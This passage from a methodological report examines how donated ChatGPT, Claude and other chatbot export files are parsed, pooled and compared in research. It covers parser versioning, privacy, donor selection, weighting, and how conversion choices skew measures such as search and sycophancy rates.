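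Carrière and colleagues did something similar with ten platforms and two fake accounts, one on an Apple device and one on Android. They collected 9 to 15 exports per account over five months. The structure of Netflix's export never changed, but Facebook's changed repeatedly. On the Android account, even the language of Facebook's file names changed, which would break a parser that looks for files by their English names.

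For chatbots, the test account should contain at least one example of everything the study measures, such as an edited question, a regenerated answer, a web search, an answer with reasoning, an uploaded file and a generated image. Someone then writes down what each chat contains and requests an export every two weeks. *How to Drill Into Silos* (Leschke, Pöhn and Pallas, 2024) sets out a method for such research-only accounts. It warns that fake profiles may break a service's terms and that the company may deactivate them. It also recommends reminders, because researchers forget to use the accounts.

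A fault that affects only some users may not show up in a test account. According to Martian Software's *Download ChatKeeper* (2026), the loss of ChatGPT data doesn't appear to affect everyone. If a problem affected one account in ten at random, it would go undetected 90 per cent of the time with one test account and 35 per cent with ten (0.9 to the power of 10). Test accounts are therefore better for detecting format changes, which eventually reach everyone, than for detecting losses that affect only some users.

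### Versioned adapters and test files

When the checks find a new format, the team should write a new adapter for it and keep the old one, as Portable AI Memory requires. The program should choose the adapter by the file's structure rather than the request date or file name, because a company may introduce a format gradually and both chatbots use the same file name. If the structure matches no known version, the program should set the file aside for someone to examine. For Claude exports, pond does some of this. It reports an error if the file isn't a JSON list or if a conversation lacks an identifier or a valid start date. If only one conversation is faulty, it still processes the rest.

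Each adapter needs a test file with known results. The Claude test file in pond has five invented conversations, including one with no messages and one with no title, and the test passes only if the program imports four. Invented data also lets a team publish its code without publishing anyone's chats. Amani and colleagues released mock data because they couldn't share the donated conversations.

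An invented test file contains only the problems its author thought of. A parser can pass the same test for years while the real exports change, so the team should also run it on fresh exports from its test accounts. A checklist in *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) includes "validated scripts with known accuracy rates". The team can measure a parser's accuracy rate by comparing a few hundred parsed messages with the same messages on the chatbot's website. It is best to calculate the rate separately for each field, because a parser that gets every message's author right may still lose a fifth of the citations.

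### Storing the request date and rerunning old files

The team should store each raw file with its request and download dates. OpenAI can take days to prepare an export, and it isn't clear when during that time it copies the chats. If a volunteer requests an export on Monday and downloads it on Friday, a missing chat from Wednesday is not evidence of a loss.

The record should also include what the volunteer agreed to share. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes CANDOR, a system for collecting donated data that lets people choose which platforms, types of data and periods they contribute. CANDOR stores these choices with the archive, so researchers can tell data that someone withheld from data that is missing for another reason. Without that record, if a volunteer withheld the month of their divorce, the gap would look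 like an export error.

After correcting a parser, the team should run it on all the raw files, including those already converted. Otherwise a change in the code can look like a change in people's behaviour. For example, if the old parser missed every web search and the team uses the corrected one only on new files, ChatGPT will seem to have started searching on the day of the correction.

Programs that skip unchanged chats to save time can fail to restore replies that were missing from an earlier export. pond skips a Claude conversation if its `updated_at` is no later than the last import. If a July export lacked some replies and the user hasn't touched the chat since June, pond skips the chat when importing a complete export in August, and the replies stay missing. ChatKeeper's `--force` option gets around a similar problem.

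Comparing the tables from before and after a rerun shows whether the correction changed anything it shouldn't have. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *An Automated Data Monitoring Toolkit and the AI Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) introduces Binoc, a program that writes changelogs for datasets that have none. The lab built it to track US federal data, so it may need adapting for chats. Even a count of added, removed and altered rows would reveal that a fix for citations had deleted every message containing an emoji.

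### What raw files cost in privacy

This reprocessing depends on keeping the raw files, which are among the most sensitive data a study can hold. Removing names isn't enough to make them anonymous. Zhao and colleagues warn that automated tools miss nicknames and local references, and that details that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined.

Comparing two exports reveals which chats a volunteer deleted, and those may be the ones they least want a stranger to read. The comparison can run on the volunteer's computer and send back only the number of missing chats, while the volunteer checks the list privately.

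Some studies keep very little of the exported data. *Value Faces* (2026), which analysed chats from services such as WhatsApp, kept the original file in the user's browser and discarded the message text after a model had rated it. This protects participants well, but if the parser had mixed up two speakers, no one could have gone back and corrected the ratings. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) reduced donated ChatGPT histories to five fields and kept no link between the participants and their data, so the researchers couldn't delete someone's history on request or ask anyone about a missing chat.

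CANDOR leaves the decision to each study. Some studies may keep raw archives for a time under restricted access, while others have to delete them after processing. For a study that has to delete them, a log like this invented one preserves most of the evidence about the file's quality:

```
{"participant": "p-017", "provider": "chatgpt",
 "requested": "2026-11-02", "downloaded": "2026-11-06",
 "adapter": "chatgpt-4", "unknown_paths": 0,
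 "conversations": 412, "broken_parents": 0,
 "unresolved_pointers": 3,
 "unanswered_share": {"2026-05": 0.01, "2026-06": 0.06}}
```

The log can also hold the path counts and a checksum of the archive. For later comparison, it can include a hash of each conversation and message identifier, which is a code calculated from the identifier that is impractical to reverse. Hashing the messages themselves is riskier, because anyone can calculate the hash of "yes" or "I want a divorce" and look for a match. Hashing with a secret key, stored separately from the log, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

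A log can't restore a reply that the parser missed, so recovering it requires the raw file. If the ethics committee allows the team to keep the raw files, the best compromise is to encrypt them, give access to as few people as possible, and delete them on a date the volunteers know in advance. That date should come after the team has finished checking its parser, which probably means after the reviewers have seen the paper. If the committee doesn't allow it, volunteers can keep their own archives and run a corrected parser themselves, though some will have deleted the file or lost interest by then.

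## How donation studies pool exports from several chatbots

A September 2026 study by Amani and colleagues appears to be the only one so far that pools donated ChatGPT and Claude exports. It also includes exports from Grok and DeepSeek, for a total of 171,264 conversations from 613 users, and compares how the four chatbots search the web. *ShareChat* (2025) also covers ChatGPT and Claude, but it uses chats that users published as share links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) left its Claude chats out of an analysis because of "schema incompatibility".

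The September study shows that researchers can put the exports into one table, but comparing the chatbots is harder. ChatGPT supplied 84 per cent of the conversations. Claude searched the web less often than ChatGPT in the donated chats, but about six times as often when both companies' models received the same prompts.

### InVivoGPT, the source of the method

Amani and colleagues took their method and nearly all their ChatGPT data from InVivoGPT, the collection of 300 people's chat histories used in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They added data from ten more ChatGPT donors and about 100 users each of Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

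The InVivoGPT team recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. They requested an export, uploaded it to the team's website and filled in a survey. The team paid $2 for the survey, $5 for the conversations and up to $5 more for optional files, including images and answer ratings. It didn't collect the export file that contains names, email addresses and phone numbers.

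The team describes this as donation under the GDPR's right of access, but 49.7 per cent of participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR doesn't generally apply. The study therefore also depended on OpenAI offering exports outside Europe.

Donated histories have a big advantage over chats that researchers record as they happen, because people wrote many of the donated chats before they had heard of the study. InVivoGPT began collecting histories in July 2025, but the chats go back to December 2022. In WildChat, a public collection from a chatbot service built on OpenAI's models, users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared. InVivoGPT's donors had 6.0 turns per conversation, compared with 2.6 for 300 of WildChat's most active users. Some of that difference may arise because people prefer to have long conversations on ChatGPT's own website.

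InVivoGPT, which covers only ChatGPT, also found that the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Researchers studying flattery would want the same measurement for Claude, but no one seems to have published it.

Some measurements would need a new method for Claude. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, which used 80 of the InVivoGPT donors, found that ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of 2,050 memories without an explicit request from the user. The researchers used ChatGPT's tool messages to trace each memory to its source, but Claude's separate memory file may not show what prompted an entry.

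### One schema for four exports

For each chatbot, Amani and colleagues extracted the user's prompts, answers, web search calls, search queries, URLs of the pages found and citations. They stored these in a common schema of conversations, turns, queries, search results, cited pages and other metadata. If an export didn't provide a field, they left it empty.

The studies define a turn as a user's prompt and the model's response to it, so a response from either chatbot counts once, even if the export splits it into several pieces. But the definition doesn't specify how to count a prompt with two regenerated responses.

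Such details seem to affect the published totals. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports 825,672 turns in 138,231 conversations. Amani and colleagues' ChatGPT collection has more conversations (143,730) but fewer turns (690,754), though both papers define a turn the same way. One team may have counted abandoned branches while the other didn't, or they may have filtered the messages differently.

A field can also be empty more often for one chatbot than for another. The paper's averages for search queries cover only turns "with available Web queries". It reports 48,226 ChatGPT queries and an average of 3.07 per prompt, which implies that queries were available for about 15,700 turns, or 37 per cent of the ChatGPT turns with a search. The same calculation for Claude gives about 96 per cent.

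The missing ChatGPT queries are probably not a random selection either. Turns with available queries returned 43 links on average, compared with 28 for all ChatGPT turns with a search. A researcher who used the first group to represent all ChatGPT searches would overstate how many links they returned.

DeepSeek's exports attach citations only to search results, so the researchers couldn't observe citations that the model produced from memory. Their absence from the data is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek is more careful than ChatGPT.

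Amani and colleagues link to their code in a public repository, AgenticSearchLens, and plan to delete the donated chats within three years of the study's end. Other researchers can run the code on the team's mock data, but they can't recalculate the results or find out why the turn counts differ.

### How unequal the pool is

This table uses Amani and colleagues' totals. The averages in the last two columns are calculated from them.

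| Chatbot | Users | Conversations | Conversations per user | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 143,730 | 464 | 4.8 |
| Claude | 102 | 9,267 | 91 | 6.9 |
| Grok | 100 | 9,005 | 90 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 9,262 | 92 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT users were 51 per cent of the donors but supplied 84 per cent of the conversations, while Claude users were 17 per cent of the donors and supplied 5 per cent.

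The ChatGPT donors' use is five times the Claude donors' partly because of recruitment, so the gap may not hold for users in general. InVivoGPT, which supplied 300 of the 310 ChatGPT donors, accepted only people with at least 100 conversations. The Claude donors average fewer than 100, so the same rule can't have applied to all of them.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) had no such minimum, so it gives an idea of how much the rule matters. Its 1,252 donors, from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, had an average of 162 conversations and a median of 60, so more than half would have been too inactive for InVivoGPT. The countries differ, so 162 is not the right figure for InVivoGPT's population, but it is much closer to Claude's 91 than 464 is.

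The four user counts in the table add up to the total of 613. Either no one donated exports from two chatbots, or the total counts those people twice. The study therefore does not compare how ChatGPT and Claude respond to the same person. Such a comparison would control for many of the differences between the two chatbots' users.

### Weighting by person, conversation or turn

With so much variation between donors, an average depends heavily on what the researcher counts. Suppose Ada has one chat of 90 turns with 9 searches and another of 10 turns with 5 searches. Ben has one chat of 20 turns and no searches. Their combined search rate could be any of these:

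| Equal weight for each | Calculation | Search rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 14 searches in 120 turns | 11.7% |
| Conversation | average of 10%, 50% and 0% | 20% |
| Person | average of 14% for Ada and 0% for Ben | 7% |

Weighting by turn gives the chance that a randomly chosen answer involved a search. This helps estimate a chatbot's total search traffic, but someone with 10,000 turns counts a hundred times as much as someone with 100. Weighting by person describes the average user's experience, which is usually the relevant measure for a question about flattery. However, rates for people with only a few turns are very noisy, so a study may need a minimum number of turns per person. Weighting by conversation stops one very long chat from dominating, but people who start many chats still count more.

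In a pooled study, the researcher also has to decide how much weight to give each chatbot. Across all the turns in Amani and colleagues' data, the search rate is 5.8 per cent, which mostly reflects ChatGPT. If each chatbot counts equally, the rate is 4.8 per cent. Reporting the chatbots separately, as the paper does, is usually better.

Estimates of AI use can differ widely depending on whether a study counts people or submissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Prolific workers used ChatGPT to answer paid studies. It matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with the times of 712,930 study submissions. About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT's help at least once, but only 1 per cent of the submissions involved it.

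21 workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate would fall from 1.00 to 0.40 per cent. Such concentration also makes results less certain than they would be with the same number of independent rows. Sehgal and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of workers, and got a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.32 per cent. Treating every submission as independent would have given roughly 0.97 to 1.02 per cent, an interval about one-thirteenth as wide.

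In the Claude data, the 1,696 turns with a search come from at most 102 people. For some results, such as the accuracy of claims, Amani and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling responses rather than people. Those intervals are too narrow if a few donors supplied most of the searches.

### Why the order of the search rates reverses

Amani and colleagues measured web search in the donated chats and in a controlled experiment. In the experiment, they sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company through its API, the interface that programs use instead of the chat website. The second column shows rates calculated from their totals.

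| Chatbot and API model | Donated turns with a search | Searches triggered by 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.3-chat | 6.1% | 140 |
| Claude, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 825 |
| Grok, Grok-4.3 | 5.6% | 766 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 4.8% | 584 |

In the donated data, ChatGPT has the highest search rate and Claude the lowest, but in the experiment Claude's rate is higher than ChatGPT's. A chatbot's search rate depends on what people ask, which model answers and what instructions the model has, so neither column gives a "true" rate.

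Amani and colleagues took all 1,000 of the experiment's prompts from the ChatGPT donations, choosing 500 that had triggered a search and 500 that had not. Prompts that led ChatGPT to search are therefore about eight times as common in the experiment as among the donated ChatGPT turns.

But this selection can't explain Claude's result. Even if Claude searched for all 500 prompts that had made ChatGPT search, its other 325 searches must have come from the 500 prompts that hadn't. Claude therefore searched for at least 65 per cent of the second group, and even that minimum is about 25 times the rate in the donated Claude chats.

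The experiment also used only the first message of each conversation, whereas donated turns include follow-ups such as "make it shorter" and "thanks", which rarely need a search. The donated prompts differ between chatbots too. Travel and shopping questions often trigger searches, while programming questions seldom do. GitHub, Stack Overflow and Microsoft's documentation were among the most common sites in Claude's search results, which suggests that many Claude donors asked about programming.

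Dates matter because web search became more common over time on all four platforms. A turn from before a chatbot offered search counts as a turn without a search. If, hypothetically, 60 per cent of Claude's turns came from such a period, the search rate in the remaining turns would be 6.6 per cent rather than 2.6. The ChatGPT histories start in December 2022, so they have the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree.

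The model also has a large effect on how often a chatbot searches. ChatGPT had originally searched when answering 500 of the 1,000 prompts, but GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140. GPT-4.1-mini searched for 417 and o4-mini for 634. The donated chats come from a mixture of models, and the Claude exports don't identify which ones.

To test how instructions affect searching, Amani and colleagues took the search rules from published copies of OpenAI's system prompts, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation. They gave each OpenAI model the rules written for the others. o4-mini's searches fell from 634 to 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's rules, while GPT-5.3-chat's rose only from 140 to 169 with o4-mini's. The instructions clearly affected how often the models searched, but the choice of model had a larger effect. The test covered only OpenAI's models, so it can't show how much Claude's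 825 searches depended on the instructions it received through the API.

Finally, the two columns rely on different records. The researchers could observe the calls directly in the experiment, but in the donated data they could count a search only if the export recorded it. An export that omitted tool calls from old Claude chats would lower Claude's measured search rate without leaving an obvious gap.

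The experiment is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searches far more readily than GPT-5.3-chat under the tested API settings. The donated data show how often searches occurred in these people's chats. To compare the two websites, a researcher could match the donated turns by month and topic, or send the same new prompts through both websites on the same day.

More searching didn't consistently improve Claude's answers. An AI judge gave Claude's answers to the 825 prompts an average factuality score of 3.29 out of 5 with search and 3.41 without it. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50 on its 140 prompts. These scores may be unreliable, because human raters who checked 30 answers agreed on factuality hardly more often than they would have by chance.

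Privacy rules make the scores for donated chats even harder to compare. To avoid sending one company's chats to another, Amani and colleagues generally used a judge from the same company as the chatbot, such as Claude Haiku 3.5 for Claude and GPT-4o-mini for ChatGPT. A higher score for Claude could then mean that its answers were better or that its judge tends to give higher scores. One solution is to have both judges rate the same invented conversations, which would show whether one consistently gives lower scores.

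### Who ends up donating

The donors in these studies have passed through several rounds of selection. Sehgal and colleagues publish unusually complete figures for theirs, whose ChatGPT histories came from an earlier study in winter 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answered both eligibility questions | 4,600 | |
| Used ChatGPT weekly and had used their account for at least a month | 2,884 | 62.7% |
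| Completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history | 767 | 26.6% |
| Later uploaded their Prolific records | 425 | 55.4% |
| Had records from the period their ChatGPT history covered | 408 | 96.0% |

The final sample is 9 per cent of the initial 4,600 people. Those 4,600 were already a selected group, since they had completed more than ten Prolific studies and said they used ChatGPT.

The researchers compared the 425 people who returned with the 342 who didn't. Their ChatGPT use was almost identical, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. This is reassuring about dropout at the later stage, but everyone in that comparison had already donated a ChatGPT history. A larger group of 2,117 eligible people didn't complete the donation, so their histories aren't available for a similar comparison. With a short survey before the donation request, researchers could at least compare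 this group's age, reported use and privacy concerns with those of donors.

A low completion rate is normal for this method. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80 per cent were willing to donate, but only a third of those, about 27 per cent of the total, succeeded. They also cite evidence that donation rates and donor characteristics differ between platforms. These differences matter for pooling because a bias might largely cancel out in a comparison of ChatGPT and Claude only if it affected both equally. If people who discuss their marriages with Claude are especially reluctant to donate, for instance, the Claude sample will have too few of the chats where flattery could do the most harm.

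Of the 408 workers Sehgal and colleagues studied, 76.5 per cent used an AI service other than ChatGPT more than once a month. A ChatGPT export is therefore an incomplete record of most donors' use of AI. Researchers may also be able to recruit people who use both ChatGPT and Claude and ask for both exports. These people may use the two chatbots for different tasks, so researchers would still have to match topics.

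Several papers can also use the same group of donors. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) use the same 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. Those people did paid online work for Clickworker, another crowdsourcing site, and two-thirds were men. If all three papers found the same pattern, it would be evidence from one sample, not three. The same applies to InVivoGPT and the ChatGPT part of the four-chatbot study.

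Reusing donations also raises a question about consent. When Sehgal and colleagues asked their earlier donors for Prolific records, the consent form said the researchers might connect the responses to "prior research records" but didn't mention the ChatGPT histories. The university's ethics board approved this. Still, some people might have refused if they had known the researchers would check whether they had used ChatGPT on paid tasks. Researchers who plan to combine a person's ChatGPT and Claude exports should tell the person before asking for the second export.

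### Data from a commercial provider

Researchers can also get conversations from a company that has already recruited the users. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed ChatGPT and Gemini histories from Measure Protocol, a firm that pays people who choose to share their data. The dataset covers 2,626 users in the United States and more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025.

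This is more than four times as many people as in Amani and colleagues' study, and the researchers didn't have to guide anyone through an export. They received conversations without direct identifiers. However, they depend on the supplier's processing. If the supplier's software dropped some replies, the researchers might find the gaps by checking the delivered conversations, but they couldn't trace the cause without the original files.

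The commercial dataset is split even more unevenly between chatbots than the donated one. Wang and colleagues studied conversations about money and health, and only about 3,000 of roughly 84,600 were from Gemini, so their combined results are very weak evidence about Gemini. For example, they found that a varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated questions when answers were short, but the link was weaker when answers were long. This pattern could be absent or even reversed in the Gemini chats without visibly changing the combined result.

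They also define "conversation" differently. In sessions with more than ten prompts, their program checks whether consecutive prompts share uncommon words, and starts a new conversation when a longer prompt shares none with the previous one. A single ChatGPT chat about a mortgage and then a sore knee could become two conversations. This makes sense for studying topics, but it means their conversation counts can't be compared with Amani and colleagues'.

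### Extracting data before upload

*Privacy preserving local analysis of digital trace data* (2021) introduced Port, a general tool for extracting and reviewing data on the participant's own device. The researcher supplies a Python script, and the participant sends the result by pressing a button marked "Donate extracted data". The Data Donation Module, another open-source tool that Zhao and colleagues review, also filters data in the browser and can link it to a questionnaire.

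How much a tool should remove from a chat export depends on the research question. Dona, a tool for messaging apps, sends the times and lengths of messages but not their text. A similar tool for chatbots could compare how long ChatGPT's and Claude's answers are, but it couldn't detect flattery. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept the text and ran a script on participants' computers to remove names and contact details before upload. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* describes an automated process that removed identifying details "immediately upon ingestion", which normally means after upload. The team may also have removed details before upload, but volunteers should know which details leave their computer. Epoch AI's upload page doesn't mention removing names from the chats.

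A tool described as local may still upload chats to a server. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental effects of AI, asked participants to count their ChatGPT queries with a Google Colab notebook and report only the totals. Colab normally runs on Google's servers, so participants would have uploaded their chats to Google, though not to the researchers. The instructions nevertheless said that the conversation file would be "saved locally and temporarily". The notebook also took a single file called `conversations.json`, so today it would fail or undercount for people whose exports contain numbered files.

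Researchers comparing search rates could use a Port-style script that converts each ChatGPT or Claude export on the donor's device and sends only the number of turns and searches for each month. From those counts, they could calculate searches per turn or per person and compare the same months, without anyone uploading a conversation. To also match the chats by topic, the script would have to classify them on the device, and the researchers would have to trust labels they couldn't check against the text.

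## How conversion choices alter comparisons of chatbot behaviour

Two chatbots that behave identically can get different scores after conversion, depending on which answers the parser counts, what it includes in an answer, and how it treats fields that only one provider exports. A better parser can fix some of these problems. But no parser can recover information that the export doesn't contain, and in those cases it is better to drop the measure.

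### Three sycophancy rates from the same prompts

Suppose people send ChatGPT 100 prompts, and 30 of the first answers are sycophantic. They regenerate 20 of those 100 answers and keep the new versions. In 15 of these cases, the first answer is sycophantic and the new one isn't. In the other 5, neither version is sycophantic.

| Answers counted | Sycophantic | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 30 | 100 | 30% |
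| All versions | 30 | 120 | 25% |
| Active path | 15 | 100 | 15% |

Now suppose Claude gives the same answers and its users regenerate the same 20, but its export keeps only the final version of each. Claude's rate is 15 per cent. A researcher who compares this with ChatGPT's first answers will report that ChatGPT is twice as sycophantic. Counting all of ChatGPT's versions still leaves a gap of 10 percentage points. Only ChatGPT's active path gives the correct result of no difference.

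Comparing active paths can also mislead. If Claude's users had never regenerated an answer, its export would show a sycophancy rate of 30 per cent against ChatGPT's 15, although the first answers were equally sycophantic. The active path contains the answers people ended up with, which depend partly on how often they regenerate. First answers are a better measure of the chatbot's own tendency, but they can be compared only if both exports contain them.

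When one export has only final versions, a researcher can calculate limits for the rate of sycophancy in first answers. Suppose 15 of Claude's 100 final answers are sycophantic and its users regenerated at most 20. If all 20 discarded answers were sycophantic and their replacements weren't, the first-answer rate was 35 per cent. If every sycophantic final answer replaced one that wasn't, the rate was 0. ChatGPT's 30 per cent lies within that range, so the comparison is inconclusive. If Claude's users had regenerated at most 3 answers, the range would be 12 to 18 per cent, and ChatGPT's first answers would be more sycophantic than Claude's.

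To compare the chatbots fairly, a researcher should match ChatGPT's active path with Claude's final versions and report the result as a rate for the answers people kept. The researcher should compare first answers only if a test has shown that both exports include them. If nobody knows which versions Claude's export contains and users often regenerate answers, the researcher should drop the measure. Researchers should handle edited prompts separately because the question changed as well as the answer.

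In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found markers of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. They selected logs that showed signs of delusion, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary users. It also leaves out the ChatGPT answers that people replaced, because the researchers used the active path.

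The active path was a sensible choice for this dataset. Ten participants supplied JSON files, while the others sent PDF, Word or HTML files, which are unlikely to contain every discarded version. When a conversation had no current node, Moore and colleagues fell back on the branch with the longest chain of messages, which is a weaker choice. Tool calls add nodes, so this rule could select an abandoned answer that involved ten tool steps over the short answer the user kept.

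Conversion can also affect the labels. In the same study, a Google Gemini model labelled each message using the three messages before it as context. If another team's parser left tool output in the list, those three messages could all be web pages, and the context would omit the opinion that the chatbot was praising. For both chatbots, the context should contain only visible messages.

### What the share pages of five chatbots preserve

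*ShareChat* shows how uneven the fields can be when one dataset combines records from several chatbots. It contains 142,808 conversations, with 660,293 turns, from pages that users chose to publish. These pages are not account exports, so they don't show how OpenAI's or Anthropic's export files are structured.

The researchers found the links through the Internet Archive, opened each page in an automated browser and saved its contents. Some pages hid material until a reader clicked on it, such as Claude's thinking, so the program clicked too. The dataset has these fields:

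| Field | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Source citations | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Thinking blocks | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Code artifacts | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Analysis blocks | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Time of each turn | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Model version | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
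| View and share counts | no | no | no | no | yes |

A "no" means the dataset lacks the field, but the chatbot may still have the feature. For example, ChatGPT cites web pages, but the dataset has no citation field for it.

Text is the only field that all five chatbots share, and even the text is a weak basis for comparing ChatGPT (102,740 conversations) with Claude (946). The Claude conversations have no dates, so a researcher can't match them to ChatGPT conversations from the same months. People also choose which conversations to publish. They might share an absurdly flattering answer as a joke and keep a conversation about their marriage private, so it is hard to predict which way their choices would bias a sycophancy rate.

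### Answer length when one export includes reasoning

Suppose ChatGPT and Claude both write 200-word answers, and each produces 300 words of reasoning before half of its answers. If the parser keeps the reasoning only for Claude, Claude's average is 350 words and ChatGPT's is 200. Claude appears to write 75 per cent more, although the answers are the same length.

*ShareChat* reports that ChatGPT's responses average 1,230 tokens (words or parts of words) and Claude's average 576. The table of averages doesn't show whether these figures include thinking blocks and code artifacts. If Claude's average includes thinking, its visible answers average fewer than 576 tokens. If it excludes artifacts, which hold code and documents outside the main answer, it may omit programs that ChatGPT would have written in the answer itself. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller.

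A fair comparison of answer length counts only the text that each chatbot presented as its answer, and applies one rule to code and documents from both. Comparing similar tasks also helps, since a program and a birthday message differ greatly in length. Researchers can study the length of the reasoning separately, for models and periods in which both exports contain it. If the converted table merged reasoning with answers and the team no longer has the original files, it should not compare answer length.

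### Response time when timestamps may differ

*ShareChat* has timestamps for individual turns only from ChatGPT and Grok. It calculates the intervals between messages and removes values above the 99th percentile. On average, ChatGPT took 18.4 seconds to respond and Grok took 24.6. Users took 1,580 seconds to reply to ChatGPT and 931 to reply to Grok.

The description of this method doesn't specify whether a response's timestamp marks its start or its end. The difference could reverse the ranking. Grok's responses average 1,142 tokens, so at an assumed 100 tokens a second, writing one takes about 11 seconds. If Grok's times mark the end of a response and ChatGPT's mark the start, Grok began responding after roughly 13 seconds, sooner than ChatGPT.

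Missing times caused little trouble here because they affected only 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's turns. The researchers interpolated each missing time between two known ones or dropped the turn, and found that the results stayed stable. With more gaps, interpolation would be risky. If a user wrote at 09:00 and again at 09:10, an answer between them with no recorded time would be placed at 09:05, giving a response time of five minutes even if it had appeared within seconds.

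The researchers also found that ChatGPT's responses came faster later in a conversation, while Grok's came more slowly. A trend within one chatbot is safer to rely on than a comparison of averages, provided that the chatbot's timestamps always mark the same event. But the researchers warn that ChatGPT's data span four model upgrades. Also, only long conversations have a thirtieth turn, so many early turns come from conversations, and perhaps models, that are missing from the late turns. Tracking each conversation from its first turn would remove much of this problem.

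Until a test has established what both timestamps mark, researchers should drop the comparison between chatbots and limit themselves to changes within each one.

### Missing tool blocks and missing sources

A missing tool block can mean that the chatbot didn't use a tool or that the export didn't record its use. Suppose two chatbots each search the web for 100 of 1,000 prompts. One export records every search, giving a rate of 10 per cent. The other doesn't record tool use for 600 of the prompts, including 60 for which the chatbot searched. The parser finds only the remaining 40 searches, and dividing by 1,000 gives a rate of 4 per cent.

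Dividing by the 400 prompts with complete records would give the correct 10 per cent, but the researcher has to know which prompts those are. Selecting only prompts that have a tool block would give 100 per cent. A better method is to use dates and models for which a test account has shown that the export records searches. If that is impossible, the measured rate is only a minimum. The comparison should leave out tool use if an export never contains tool blocks, or if it tends to omit a particular kind of tool use, such as failed searches.

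Missing sources cause the same confusion. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of how users react to answers in *ShareChat* and WildChat, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin found wording like a citation in 10.3 per cent of answers from Perplexity, an AI search service. Of these, 39.8 per cent had no web address, link or source object in the record, which is 4.1 per cent of all Perplexity's answers.

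Perplexity's answers often refer to sources that the audited dataset doesn't include. Users may have seen sources that the collection program didn't save, so the audit can't establish whether Perplexity provided them. A human check of 50 flagged cases found that about 95 per cent were correct, but this confirms only that the sources were missing from the record.

There is good reason to suspect that the dataset is missing sources. *ShareChat* describes Perplexity as consistently presenting its sources, yet only 49.4 per cent of the Perplexity conversations in the dataset contain any. Questions that didn't need a source seem unlikely to account for half the conversations on a search service. Opening a sample of the original pages and looking for the missing sources would settle the matter. Until someone does this, a rate of unsupported citations shouldn't be used to rank chatbots.

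### Trends that cross a format change

If one export changes halfway through a study, it can create an apparent trend that reverses a ranking. Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 answers a month. Of the 900 ordinary text answers, 180 are sycophantic, as are 60 of the 100 replies to image requests, so the overall rate is 24 per cent. Then the export begins to omit the image replies, as some ChatGPT exports did from June 2026. The parser now finds 180 sycophantic answers out of 900, or 20 per cent.

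If Claude's rate is 22 per cent throughout, ChatGPT appears more sycophantic than Claude before the change and less sycophantic after it, even though neither chatbot has changed. Leaving out image replies in both periods gives ChatGPT a steady rate of 20 per cent. This is a fair measure of the trend in text answers, but it excludes the replies in which ChatGPT flattered people most.

The team can find out how much of the fall comes from the export by comparing two exports of the same old conversations, one made before the change and one after. It can then restrict the measure to content that appears in both versions. It should also check whether the omission affects all donors equally, because a change in who donates can produce a similar fall.

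If there are no overlapping exports, the researcher can report the two periods separately. If the format changed at about the same time as the model, the researcher should drop the trend, because the data can't separate the effects of the two changes. Claude's steady rate doesn't help, because a change to either ChatGPT's export format or its model would leave Claude's rate the same.

### Shared fields or richer fields

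Researchers can handle these mismatches by using only the fields that every provider supplies. This keeps the method simple and stops them from crediting one chatbot for information that another's export can't contain. However, it can remove most of the evidence, or a whole chatbot. Biswas and Lin left Claude out of their analysis because its records didn't fit their common feature extraction. This removed at most 911 of the 129,584 conversations in their copy of the dataset, which hardly affects an average across chatbots, but their results can't support any conclusion about Claude.

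Comparisons based on shared fields can also be unfair, because the same field may capture more of one chatbot's behaviour than another's. Biswas and Lin found a written web address in 0.5 per cent of Perplexity's answers and 2.5 per cent of the answers in WildChat, which come from OpenAI's models. Perplexity's sources are usually in separate fields, so counting only the addresses in the text makes the search service appear to provide fewer sources.

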